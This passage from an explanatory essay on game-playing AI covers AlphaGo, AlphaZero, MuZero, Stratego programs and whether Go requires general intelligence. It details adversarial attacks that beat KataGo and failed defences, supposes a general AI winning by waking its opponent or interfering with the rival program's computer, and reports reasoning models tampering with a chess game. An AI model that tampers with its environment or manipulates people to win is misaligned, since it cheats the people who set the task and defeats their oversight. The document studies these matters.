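Imitation alone was unlikely to produce a player much better than the people it copied. DeepMind therefore had the network play against copies of itself for a day, and adjusted it so that moves from won games became more likely and moves from lost games less likely. This kind of trial and error is called reinforcement learning, and MENACE's beads worked on the same principle. But adjusting a network for one position also affects similar positions, unlike changing the beads in one matchbox. A network can therefore give sensible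 probabilities for new positions, which is essential in a game as large as Go. Plaat reports that the network, without any search, won 11% of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program of the older kind, before the day of self-play and 85% after it.

The value network takes a position and estimates who will win, as a number between −1 and 1. It learned from 30 million positions from self-play games, each labelled with the final result, and training reduced the squared difference between the estimate and that result. DeepMind avoided using closely related positions because successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share a result, so a network trained on whole games can do well by memorising them. The training took a week on 50 graphics processors. DeepMind did not have to give the network rules for judging whether a group of stones is alive or dead, which programmers had been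 trying to write for decades.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Minimax examines every reply because a strong one may look harmless. Monte Carlo tree search, which Go programmers adopted in 2006, examines some moves more than others and deliberately leaves many unexamined. Originally, it judged a position by playing the game to the end many times with more or less random moves and counting the wins. Plaat says this raised Go programs from medium to strong amateur level. AlphaGo kept the procedure and used its networks to guide it. The search repeats four steps until time runs out.

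1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the moves that look most worth exploring until it comes to the edge of what it has already examined.
2. Expansion: it adds new positions there, and the policy network gives each possible move a starting probability.
3. Evaluation: the value network estimates who is winning. AlphaGo also played the game out quickly to the end from there, using a third, much cruder network, and averaged the two results.
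4. Backup: the program goes back along the path it took and updates the number of visits and the average result for every move on it.

The crude network in the third step predicted only 24% of expert moves, but it chose a move in two millionths of a second, about 1,500 times faster than the main policy network. The program averaged the value network's score for a position with the result of the quick game, so a score of 0.2 and a win, worth 1, gave 0.6. When time ran out, the program played the move its search had visited most often.

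The selection step decides where the effort goes. For each move, the program calculates

Q + c × P × √T / (1 + n)

and follows the move with the highest total. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the terms. Q is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, and n is the number of times the program has visited it. T is the number of visits to all the moves from that position together, and c is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy network likes and the search has neglected, and it shrinks as the visits accumulate.

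Suppose a position has three possible moves and 16 simulations have passed through it, so √T is 4. With c set to 1 for simple arithmetic, the totals might be as follows.

| Move | Average result Q | Probability P | Visits n | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.5 × 4 / 11 = 0.18 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.2 | 5 | 0.2 × 4 / 6 = 0.13 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 × 4 / 2 = 0.60 | 0.70 |

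The program explores C, although C has the worst average, because the policy network rates the move fairly highly and one visit is very little evidence about it. If the second visit returns −0.5, C's average falls to −0.20, its bonus to 0.41 and its total to 0.21, so the next simulation goes to A. If the second visit went well instead, the program would keep visiting C, and C might overtake A.

AlphaGo set c to 5, while earlier Go programs mostly used values below 1, so it explored much more. To its makers' surprise, the search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the one that had improved through self-play, even though the improved network was the stronger player on its own. *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) suggests that this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the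 single best one, and a search needs alternatives. Plaat thinks this still needs more research. The improved network did provide better training data for the value network.

### The matches

Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won all but one of 500 games against the best other Go programs, but those programs were no better than strong amateurs.

AlphaGo first played a professional in October 2015, when it beat Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, 5–0 in a private match in London. It was the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul. Lee won the fourth game with the help of his move 78, which commentators call brilliant. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game also became famous. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0.

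The move numbers count both players' stones from the start of each game. Plaat says Go players have since taken new ideas from AlphaGo's games.

AlphaGo still depended on a lot of human knowledge. Besides the expert games, its networks received features that programmers had chosen, such as how many empty points a group of stones touches and whether it can escape a kind of chase called a ladder. It also needed a program to work out the position after any move and determine the winner at the end.

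### Learning without human games

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned without expert games. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe three other simplifications. The system used no hand-chosen features, only the stones on the board and a short history of recent moves. A single network produced both the move probabilities and the estimate of who was winning. The system also stopped playing quick games to the end to judge positions, because the network's own estimates had become good enough.

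The network starts with random values, so the first games are close to random play. For each move, the program runs a search of 1,600 simulations guided by the current network and counts the visits to each possible move. The proportions of visits are usually a better guide than the network's first guess, because the search has examined what the moves lead to. After the game, the program stores each position with its search proportions π and the result z, which is 1 if the player to move won and −1 if that player lost. It then adjusts the network to bring its probabilities p closer to π and its estimate v closer to z. A better network improves the next searches, which then provide better training targets. All the information about good play comes originally from the final scores.

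The adjustment makes the following quantity, known as the loss, as small as possible:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Suppose a position has three legal moves and the player to move went on to win, while the network had estimated v = 0.4. The first term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. Suppose the search gave the three moves 70%, 20% and 10% of its visits, and the network had given them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The second term multiplies each search proportion by the logarithm of the network's probability, adds the products and reverses the sign, which gives about 0.89. It would fall to its minimum for those search proportions, about 0.80, if the network's probabilities matched them exactly. The third term penalises large values of θ, which stands for all the adjustable values in the network. This makes the network less likely to memorise particular positions. The c in this term is a small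 constant unrelated to the one in the search formula.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, according to lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024). A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version 100–0. It used four of Google's specialised processors, while the older program had used 48. After 40 days, it was stronger than the version that had beaten Ke Jie.

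As it learned, it rediscovered much of what people know about Go. Plaat describes how it found the standard sequences of corner moves, simple ones first and more elaborate ones later, and replaced some sequences it had played often early on with better ones. It also found strong sequences outside the human tradition.

AlphaGo Zero learned "from scratch" in the sense that it used no human games. But DeepMind supplied the legal moves in every position, the scoring rule, and a simulator in which the program could play millions of games using only electricity and processor time. The network's design suited a square grid, and the training used the fact that rotating or reflecting the board does not change a position's value.

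### One algorithm, three separate players

Late in 2017, DeepMind applied nearly the same procedure to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. Silver, Hubert and colleagues described the new version, AlphaZero, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). They used the same search and network design, and almost all the same settings, for Go, chess and shogi, and matched each trained program against a leading opponent.

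| Game | Self-play games | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3 days' training) | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times are short because 5,000 specialised processors generated games at once. The chess match conditions also matter, since Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions and a fixed minute per move. In a later version of the work, Stockfish had 32 gigabytes and three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and AlphaZero still won the match.

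AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero made up for this by concentrating on far fewer lines of play, which Silver and colleagues call arguably closer to the humanlike search that Shannon had proposed. Early programmers had wanted this kind of program, known as type B, but could not write one by hand.

The name "AlphaZero" refers to both a learning algorithm and the players it produced. The algorithm works for chess, shogi and Go, and would work for many similar games. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each trained player is a narrow system. The chess network takes an eight-by-eight board described in 119 layers of numbers, and its output covers 4,672 possible moves. The Go network takes a 19-by-19 board in 17 layers and chooses among 362 moves, including a pass. A Go position therefore does not fit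 the chess network's input. Plaat adds that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well either.

AlphaZero is a better test than Deep Blue of whether a champion's methods are general, because its builders could switch it to another game by changing the rules and the format of the input and output. The same procedure then produced a new champion within a day or two. The techniques are general in that sense, but each use of them produces a player limited to one domain.

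Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that people still gave AlphaZero. Its search used the complete rules of the game to work out future positions, recognise the end of a game and score it. People also designed the encoding of boards and moves, set a maximum game length, and based the amount of randomness added during practice on the typical number of legal moves. None of this was advice about good play, but it does require a game whose rules someone can write down completely.

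### What the networks do without search

A network trained in this way can also play without search, by choosing the move it rates highest. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) gives AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. Top professionals are rated about 3,600 to 3,800, so the network alone would lose to them, while the full program would beat them almost every time.

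A small amount of search makes KataGo, a later Go program of the same family, much stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts KataGo's network without search at the level of a weak professional, with a rating of about 2,738. Eight simulations per move raise the rating to about 3,063, and 512 raise it to about 4,500, over 600 points above the best human. The program becomes superhuman at around 128 simulations per move. That is very little search compared with Deep Blue's, but these programs need it to beat the best people.

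Search also matters in training, but Liu and Wang found that a program can learn a good deal of Go without it. Their program, QZero, learned by self-play for five months on seven graphics processors, without looking ahead in training or in play. It reached 5-dan on an online Go platform, which they equate with a rating of 2,000 to 2,100. Their claim that this is comparable to AlphaGo refers to AlphaGo's network alone, rated about 2,200, and not to the program that beat Lee Sedol.

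In chess, networks come closer to top-level play without search. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), by Anian Ruoss and colleagues at DeepMind, describes a network trained on ten million games in which Stockfish had evaluated the possible moves. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. It does no search when it plays, but Stockfish searched to produce the evaluations it learned from, so much of the calculation was done before the game.

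*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Erik Jenner and colleagues, examines whether a network can do something like looking ahead within a single pass through its calculations. The researchers tested the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on chess puzzles with one clearly best line of play. The network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, so they could disturb the numbers for one square and measure how the choice of move changed. The damage was often unusually large when they disturbed the square where a piece would land on the player's following move, after the opponent's reply. They also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. When they trained a simple separate program to predict that later move from the network's internal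 numbers, it was right 92% of the time.

The disturbance experiments are the stronger evidence, because a network might contain information about a later move without using it. They show that the information affects the network's choice, at least in puzzles of this kind, but not that the network searches a tree of possible moves as minimax does, or that it looks ahead in quiet positions.

In *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz found signs that Leela's network processes information up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this varies greatly with the position. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), Elias Sandmann and colleagues identified the move the network would have chosen at each stage of its calculation. The moves generally improved at later stages, but the network sometimes discarded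 a correct solution it had found earlier. Looking ahead was one of the abilities that made chess seem to require a thinking mind, and training produced a form of it in a network that only handles chess.

### Unknown rules and hidden pieces

AlphaZero's search needs the rules to work out the result of each imagined move. MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020, learns a substitute for them. One part of its network turns the current board or screen into a list of numbers. A second part takes that list and a possible move, and predicts the next list and any immediate reward. A third gives move probabilities and an estimated value for each list. The search then runs entirely on these lists. They need not describe the full board, because the network is trained only to predict rewards, values and moves accurately.

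MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and did better than earlier programs on a standard set of 57 Atari video games, which have no simple set of rules for a search to use. MuZero learned the rules only in the sense that it learned to predict what mattered for its choices. A simulator still enforced the real rules during its practice games and supplied the score and the legal moves in the current position. As before, DeepMind trained a separate player for each game.

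In all the games discussed so far, except some of the Atari ones, players can see the full state of the game. Student of Games, which Martin Schmid and colleagues described in *Science Advances* in 2023, used one algorithm for games with and without hidden information. It played chess and Go strongly, though less well than AlphaZero, and beat leading programs at two-player poker and at Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives hunt a player whose position is mostly secret. Unlike MuZero, it had to be given the rules.

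The earlier methods are inadequate for games with hidden information, because the value of a move depends on what the player would have done in other circumstances. In Stratego, each side arranges 40 pieces whose ranks the opponent cannot see, and tries to capture the enemy flag. Advancing a weak piece boldly may scare the opponent away, but only if the player sometimes advances strong pieces the same way. A program therefore has to decide how often to make each move across all the situations that look the same to its opponent. Poker programs could keep track of every possible hand, since there are only 1,326 two-card hands in Texas hold'em, but Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements, too many to track this way.

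*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego better than any human. Self-play trains one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. When information is hidden, self-play tends to go in circles, as each new strategy beats the last and then loses to an older one. The researchers prevented this by starting training with large adjustments and a strong pull towards varied play, then reducing both together. A third network learns to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from the play so far. It can be trained on practice games because the simulator records where every piece is.

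During a game, Ataraxos uses the guessing network to generate plausible arrangements of the enemy pieces. It tries its candidate moves against each arrangement, simulates play for a while and estimates the results. It then adjusts its move probabilities once more, as it did in training but only for the current decision, and picks its move from them.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom another veteran player calls the best ever. It won 15, lost one and drew four. If the two were equally strong and the games independent, Ataraxos would win at least 15 of 16 decisive games about once in 3,900 attempts. Sokota and colleagues acknowledge that the games were not independent, because Niemeijer could change his approach between them. But that should have helped him, since Ataraxos did not adapt to him. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played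 it 40 times and won twice.

Training the Stratego program cost a few thousand dollars, while an earlier industrial attempt had cost millions and fallen short of the best humans. The researchers also used the same techniques to build the first superhuman player of Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, and the best programs so far for the cooperative card game Hanabi and the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*. The techniques work for competitive, cooperative and team games, a wider range than AlphaZero's, although each game still needed its own training.

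Much of the low cost came from fast practice, since the Stratego simulator carries out millions of moves per second. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) used an even faster simulator, running at over 40 million frames per second, for an online war game in which players see only part of the map. The program trained by self-play for a week on four graphics processors, rewarded only for winning or losing, and then beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. Sokota and colleagues think their approach will be useful for many practical decisions, but only where people can build a fast, accurate simulator.

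## The argument from AlphaGo, premise by premise

People usually argue from AlphaGo that Go does not require general intelligence, because a program without it beat the best players in the world. This argument rests on two factual premises, that AlphaGo's play was superhuman and that AlphaGo had no general intelligence. Someone could dispute either premise, or accept both and draw too wide a conclusion.

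Write S(x) for "x plays Go at a superhuman level" and G(x) for "x is generally intelligent". The argument then runs as follows.

1. The necessity claim: for every program x, if S(x), then G(x).
2. AlphaGo's play was superhuman: S(AlphaGo).
3. AlphaGo was not generally intelligent: not G(AlphaGo).
4. If the necessity claim were true, AlphaGo would be both generally intelligent and not generally intelligent. So the claim is false.

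The reasoning is valid, and one program is enough. Just as the number 2 refutes the claim that all prime numbers are odd, AlphaGo refutes the claim that mastering Go requires general AI. Its existence also refutes the stronger claim that no narrow program could ever play so well. Proving that general AI is necessary would be much harder, because even after a hundred generally intelligent Go champions, the next might be narrow.

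### What one counterexample leaves open

AlphaGo establishes only that a program without general intelligence can play Go well. Some people draw the wider conclusion that narrow competence never needs general intelligence, but for that to be true, such a program would have to be possible for every narrow task.

Chess, Othello and tic-tac-toe add more cases, but they are not a fair sample of tasks. Researchers worked on board games partly because these suited machines, as Shannon explained when he recommended chess. A list of tasks that narrow programs have mastered also leaves out any task they cannot master. Even a long list may therefore be weak evidence about tasks such as writing a good novel or running a company.

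AlphaGo does, however, refute the principle that a task requires general intelligence if humans use general abilities to do it well. Many people expected Go to require a general mind for that reason, and it didn't. Anyone who says that some other task requires general intelligence needs a different argument, such as an explanation of why no specialised algorithm could do it.

### Beating KataGo by playing badly

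The evidence that AlphaGo was superhuman is its wins over Lee Sedol and Ke Jie and the even stronger play of its successors. DeepMind retired AlphaGo in 2017, so outside researchers have mostly tested KataGo, which is freely available. The argument works just as well with KataGo, because it requires only one program that is both superhuman and narrow.

In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues looked for a way to beat KataGo that did not depend on being better at Go. They describe the result in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The researchers trained their attacking program, the adversary, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own side's moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

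The adversary looks ahead with the same kind of tree search as AlphaGo, except in how it predicts its opponent's moves. An ordinary program predicts them the same way it chooses its own, while the adversary uses KataGo's network. It can run that network on any position but has no access to the numbers inside it. During a game, it can only place stones or pass, like any other player. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the finished KataGo and learn little, so training started against an early, weak version and moved on to later ones.

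The first adversary won on a technicality. In 99.9% of games, it led KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and lose under the strict scoring rules of computer Go. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired version, lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture. The strategy also works against the unrepaired version.

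| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo needs only about a hundred simulations per move to outplay the best humans. Running ten million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps but doesn't remove the weakness. The last two rows are based on 50 games each, so the margin of error is about 10 to 15 percentage points either way, but even in KataGo's best case within that margin, it loses more often than it wins.

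Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but the adversary plays Go so badly that it loses to ordinary amateurs.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help against a top-ranked KataGo program on an online server. He won more than 90% of the games. He even won after giving the program nine handicap stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several more leading Go programs in the same way.

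AlphaGo is not available for such tests, but it probably shares the flaw with related systems. At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues trained an attacker against a private replica of AlphaZero. The attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica ran 800 simulations per move.

### Three attempts to repair the flaw

A player who knows about the ring trick can easily avoid it, and even novices can learn how. To teach KataGo to avoid it too, its developer changed the program's training in December 2022 so that a small share of practice games, at first 0.08%, began from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version running 32 simulations per move. The researchers then trained the adversary further against the improved program. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of 400 games with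 KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more. In one, they ran nine rounds of training, each time training the defender partly on games against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved defender. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the older design might learn a local method of judging groups that fails for large ones.

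None of the three defences held against newly trained attackers. These are the results with 65,536 simulations per move for the defending program.

| Defence | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 42% |
| Different network design | 78% |

The defences made attacks less reliable or increased the computation they required. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the nine-round defender, won 81% of games against it at 512 simulations per move but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting a program against any fixed attack took little computation. But protection against one kind of ring did not carry over to the next, although a human would find the differences slight and the new kind no harder to deal with.

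They also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. The attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo, at 512 simulations per move, by getting it to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo then needed to capture one stone back, but a rule forbade the move because it would have repeated an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network receives a marker for every move the rule forbids.

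Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself may rarely see these shapes, so it may learn a way of judging whether a group is safe that works in ordinary games but fails badly on rings. They suggest training against a wider population of opponents, or continuing to train the program while people attack it.

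### How much of the premise survives

Whether these defeats undermine the premise of superhuman play depends on what "reliably better than the best humans" means. KataGo reliably beats the best humans when they play normally, but it does not reliably beat a human who knows its weakness. If a superhuman player must withstand every human strategy, then KataGo, and probably AlphaGo, never met the standard.

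This saves the necessity claim only by changing it. People who expected Go to require general intelligence meant beating champions in ordinary play, which narrow programs can do. The revised claim would be that only a general intelligence can play Go without such holes. That might be true, but the evidence for it is thin. Self-play and three repairs have failed, but that doesn't show that every narrow method must fail.

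The comparison with people is also uneven. A human champion would probably notice after a game or two that he kept losing rings of stones, and Hofstadter had something like this ability in mind when he wrote about stepping outside the system. KataGo's network stays fixed while it plays, so it can lose the thousandth game in the same way as the first. But a program that kept training between games could also learn from its defeats and still only be able to play Go. And nobody can practise millions of times against a fixed copy of a champion, so we do not know how many weaknesses this would reveal in human play.

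### Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match in Seoul. He won through ordinary play, but with a two-stone handicap in all three games, meaning he had two black stones on the board before KataGo made its first move. Because of the handicap, the match challenges the premise less directly than it might seem to.

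| Game | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4½ points |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11½ points |

The first result comes from a Korean newspaper report, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026). *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), from the Guangzhou evening paper 羊城晚报, puts the handicap at about 17 points and gives the time limits. Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking.

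The final margins were smaller than the head start. In the second game, Shin began about 17 points ahead and finished 4½ ahead, so KataGo made up about 12 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin began the third game with an 18½-point lead and a 99% chance of winning, which means KataGo made up about seven points. These figures are rough, since a player who is ahead often gives up points for safety, and Shin had planned to avoid fights and hold his territory.

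Shin still did better than most people expected. According to the same Chinese report, which draws on the Korean news agency Yonhap, people in the Go world would have counted a single win as a success, and KataGo had overwhelmed other professionals at the same handicap. The match is good evidence that the best human can now beat the program with two extra stones and much more time, but it is no evidence that he could win without them. The teaching site Go Magic presents a course on the games in *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*.

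PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap, and the article opens with the claim that on 21 July Shin became the first human to defeat KataGo. But he had beaten it two days earlier, and Pelrine and others had done so years before with the ring trick. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, more exactly describes Shin as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, with a two-stone handicap.

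Pelrine gave KataGo a nine-stone handicap and won by exploiting a single weakness in its play. The best player in the world received a two-stone handicap and needed nearly five hours to beat it by 4½ points. KataGo is still well ahead of everyone in ordinary Go, which is all the premise of superhuman play requires.

### Whether AlphaGo was really narrow

Nobody seriously claims that AlphaGo was generally intelligent. But general intelligence depends on what a system could learn if it had the chance, so it isn't quite enough to point out that AlphaGo could only choose points on a Go board, which is the most obvious reason to deny that it was. A person locked in a room with only a Go board could also do nothing else, and would still have general intelligence.

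AlphaGo also fails that test. Its networks learned only from Go positions and stopped learning before each match began. DeepMind could apply the training procedure to other games, as AlphaZero showed, but AlphaGo could not do so itself. KataGo's repeated defeats cast some doubt on whether its play is superhuman in every sense, but they also make it harder to believe that the program contains a hidden general intelligence.

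François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, explains in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) why high skill misleads people about general intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and the ability to learn chess is also an ability to learn many other things. We can therefore reasonably infer intelligence from skill in people. The inference fails for a machine, which may have acquired the skill in a completely different way.

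Chollet traces the mistake to a 1973 passage by Allen Newell. Newell observed that chess players plan, evaluate, reinterpret the situation and learn in several ways, and he thought chess research would have to deal with all of these abilities. Chollet accepts that people use them when they play. But while someone who has these abilities can learn chess, a program can play chess without any of them, because "there is no clear path from the specific to the general".

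A machine can be given skill without general ability in two ways. One is to build in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue. If an engineer solves a puzzle from an intelligence test and writes the solution as a program, only the engineer has shown intelligence. Chollet compares the program to the ink and paper of a written proof. The other way is to supply an enormous amount of experience. Chollet imagines a table that stores past situations with good responses and answers each new situation by finding the most similar one. With enough examples, such a table could master any video game, though it would have almost no ability to handle unfamiliar situations.

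Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2 after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. AlphaGo Zero's millions of practice games seem similar. For Chollet, intelligence is efficiency in acquiring new skills, given how much the learner already knows, how much experience it gets and how unfamiliar the tasks are. We can infer little about intelligence from high skill until we know how much prior knowledge and experience went into it.

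This supports the premise that AlphaGo was narrow. It also supports one version of the claim that Go requires general intelligence, since the people at DeepMind needed general intelligence to build AlphaGo. But the same is true of the people who make pocket calculators, and the makers' need for general intelligence doesn't show that the program itself must have it.

Chollet's argument also weakens the idea that a champion program is a sign that general AI is close. Such a program may show only that its builders had plenty of knowledge or data to apply to one game. AlphaZero's success at three games is some evidence of more general methods. However, its builders knew in advance which games it would play, and Chollet does not count performance on tasks developers have prepared for as a test of general ability.

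If enough built-in knowledge or experience can produce skill at any task, as Chollet argues, then in principle no narrow task needs general intelligence. In practice, someone has to write the knowledge down or collect the experience, and for many tasks nobody can. Chollet's example in 2019 was driving, where 30 million recorded situations had not been enough to teach a network to drive by imitation. Where examples are scarce and situations keep changing, an ability to learn efficiently may be the only practical way to become competent.

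### The strongest player that anyone could build

Superhuman play may be far from the best play possible, so one can give up the claim that superhuman play requires general AI and still consistently hold that the best possible play does. The strongest Go player that physics allows, given a data centre's worth of hardware and normal tournament time limits, might contain a general intelligence. That intelligence could supervise a specialised player instead of choosing every move itself, and adjust the player's settings or rewrite some of its code when a game took an unusual turn.

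Go leaves a lot of room for such improvements. A game lasts about 250 moves and, under the usual scoring, almost never ends in a draw, so a small advantage in skill can add up to a reliable win. Players can also make a position as complicated as they like. A supervisor might help with KataGo's trouble with rings, for example, by noticing a large ring forming and writing a short routine to count the ring's remaining escape points. That might save a game that KataGo lost even with ten million simulations per move.

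Nobody could build a complete table of Go, because Go has far more positions than the observable universe has atoms. Such a table would play perfectly without any intelligence, as the table for tic-tac-toe does, but any player that can be built has to work with limited memory and computation. General reasoning might be a good use of some of those resources.

The supervisor might also waste processors. Scientific American's *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, an essay from the week of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, argues that the more streamlined of two otherwise equal machines will win at any precisely specified task. A hoe digs up roots better than a handaxe because it isn't also designed to cut wood. On this view, every processor the supervisor uses would be more useful searching for moves.

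The builders of a specialised player could discover beforehand much of what a supervisor could discover during a game, and put it into the player. The builders would then need general intelligence, but the player would not. Only discoveries about unforeseen positions would have to be made during the game, and nobody knows whether these matter enough to make a supervisor worthwhile. The suggestion may therefore be right, but it concerns a player far beyond any that exists. AlphaGo still shows that beating the best humans requires much less.

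### The game on paper and the match in the room

The abstract game of Go consists of positions, legal moves and a scoring rule. A Go match is an event in the world, and its outcome also depends on things such as whether the players are tired or nervous and whether somebody keeps the computers running. AlphaGo dealt only with the abstract game. It searched for moves that led to winning positions and could not represent anything else that might affect the result.

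Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a telephone call. Waking Lee Sedol at night would have made AlphaGo more likely to win the next day, but AlphaGo could never have devised this plan. A general AI aiming for the same final board position might work out the plan step by step. It could learn that its opponent is human, that people play worse after sleeping badly, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls. Each step draws on a different field, and the plan works only if the AI understands all of them.

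Effects of this kind occur even when nobody plans them. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 notes that when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, human opponents tend to assume it has already worked out an answer, so they lose confidence and avoid the fight. KataGo benefits from its reputation in this way, although it has no concept of reputation.

General AI isn't necessary for winning matches or for mastering the abstract game, since AlphaGo won its matches with good moves alone. But general intelligence can be much more useful in a match than in the abstract game, where the computing power it needs may well be better spent on search. In a match, it can find ways of winning that no search through legal moves would reveal. For example, a general AI that was weaker at Go could in principle defeat a stronger narrow program by interfering with the program's computer.

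In 2025, researchers told reasoning models (language models trained to work through problems before answering) to beat a chess engine, and found that the models sometimes tampered with the game. For this reason, *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for cheating by AI agents, includes chess and Go positions that agents must try to win against strong programs.

The Scientific American essay's rule about specialised machines therefore needs a qualification. "Make the final position a win for Black" is a precise goal, but it does not limit the means. A specialised machine has the advantage when both the goal and the means are precisely defined, as they are in the abstract game. The task is no longer narrow if anything that affects the outcome counts as a move.

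### What other tasks would have to share with Go

Three features of Go did the most to allow a narrow AI to become a champion, and anyone applying the lesson to another task should check whether that task shares them.

Go has exact rules, so a program searching ahead can work out precisely what position any sequence of moves will produce. A company that cuts its prices has no such rules for predicting how customers and competitors will respond.

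AlphaGo Zero practiced in simulation, where it could make every kind of mistake and start again with almost nothing lost. This let it acquire the vast experience that Chollet describes as a substitute for general ability. A diplomat, by contrast, cannot negotiate the same treaty a million times to see which opening offer works best.

A simple calculation also shows unambiguously who won a game of Go, and AlphaGo Zero needed no other feedback to learn good play. Nobody has a comparable calculation for the quality of a novel. A program trained to score well with some substitute for good judgement may learn to exploit the substitute's faults, much as the adversary exploited KataGo's.

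A task that lacks these features may still have a narrow solution, as the bee's skill at building shows. Having all three also doesn't guarantee that a task is easy for a narrow program. Reversing a cryptographic hash, for example, has exact rules, trials that take almost no computation, and an answer that anyone can check instantly, but no known program, narrow or general, can do it for a well-designed hash.

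## Reversing a cryptographic hash

A cryptographic hash function is a public procedure that turns any input, from a single letter to a whole film, into a short string of fixed length called a hash. A computer can calculate the hash almost instantly, but the function's designers intend that nobody can work out the input from the hash. Websites use hash functions to check passwords without storing them, and software companies publish hashes so that customers can check that a download is intact.

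One of the most widely used is SHA-256, which the US National Security Agency designed. Its output is always 256 bits long, and people usually write it as 64 digits in base 16, with the letters a to f standing for 10 to 15. These are the outputs for two inputs that differ in one letter:

```
hello  2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824
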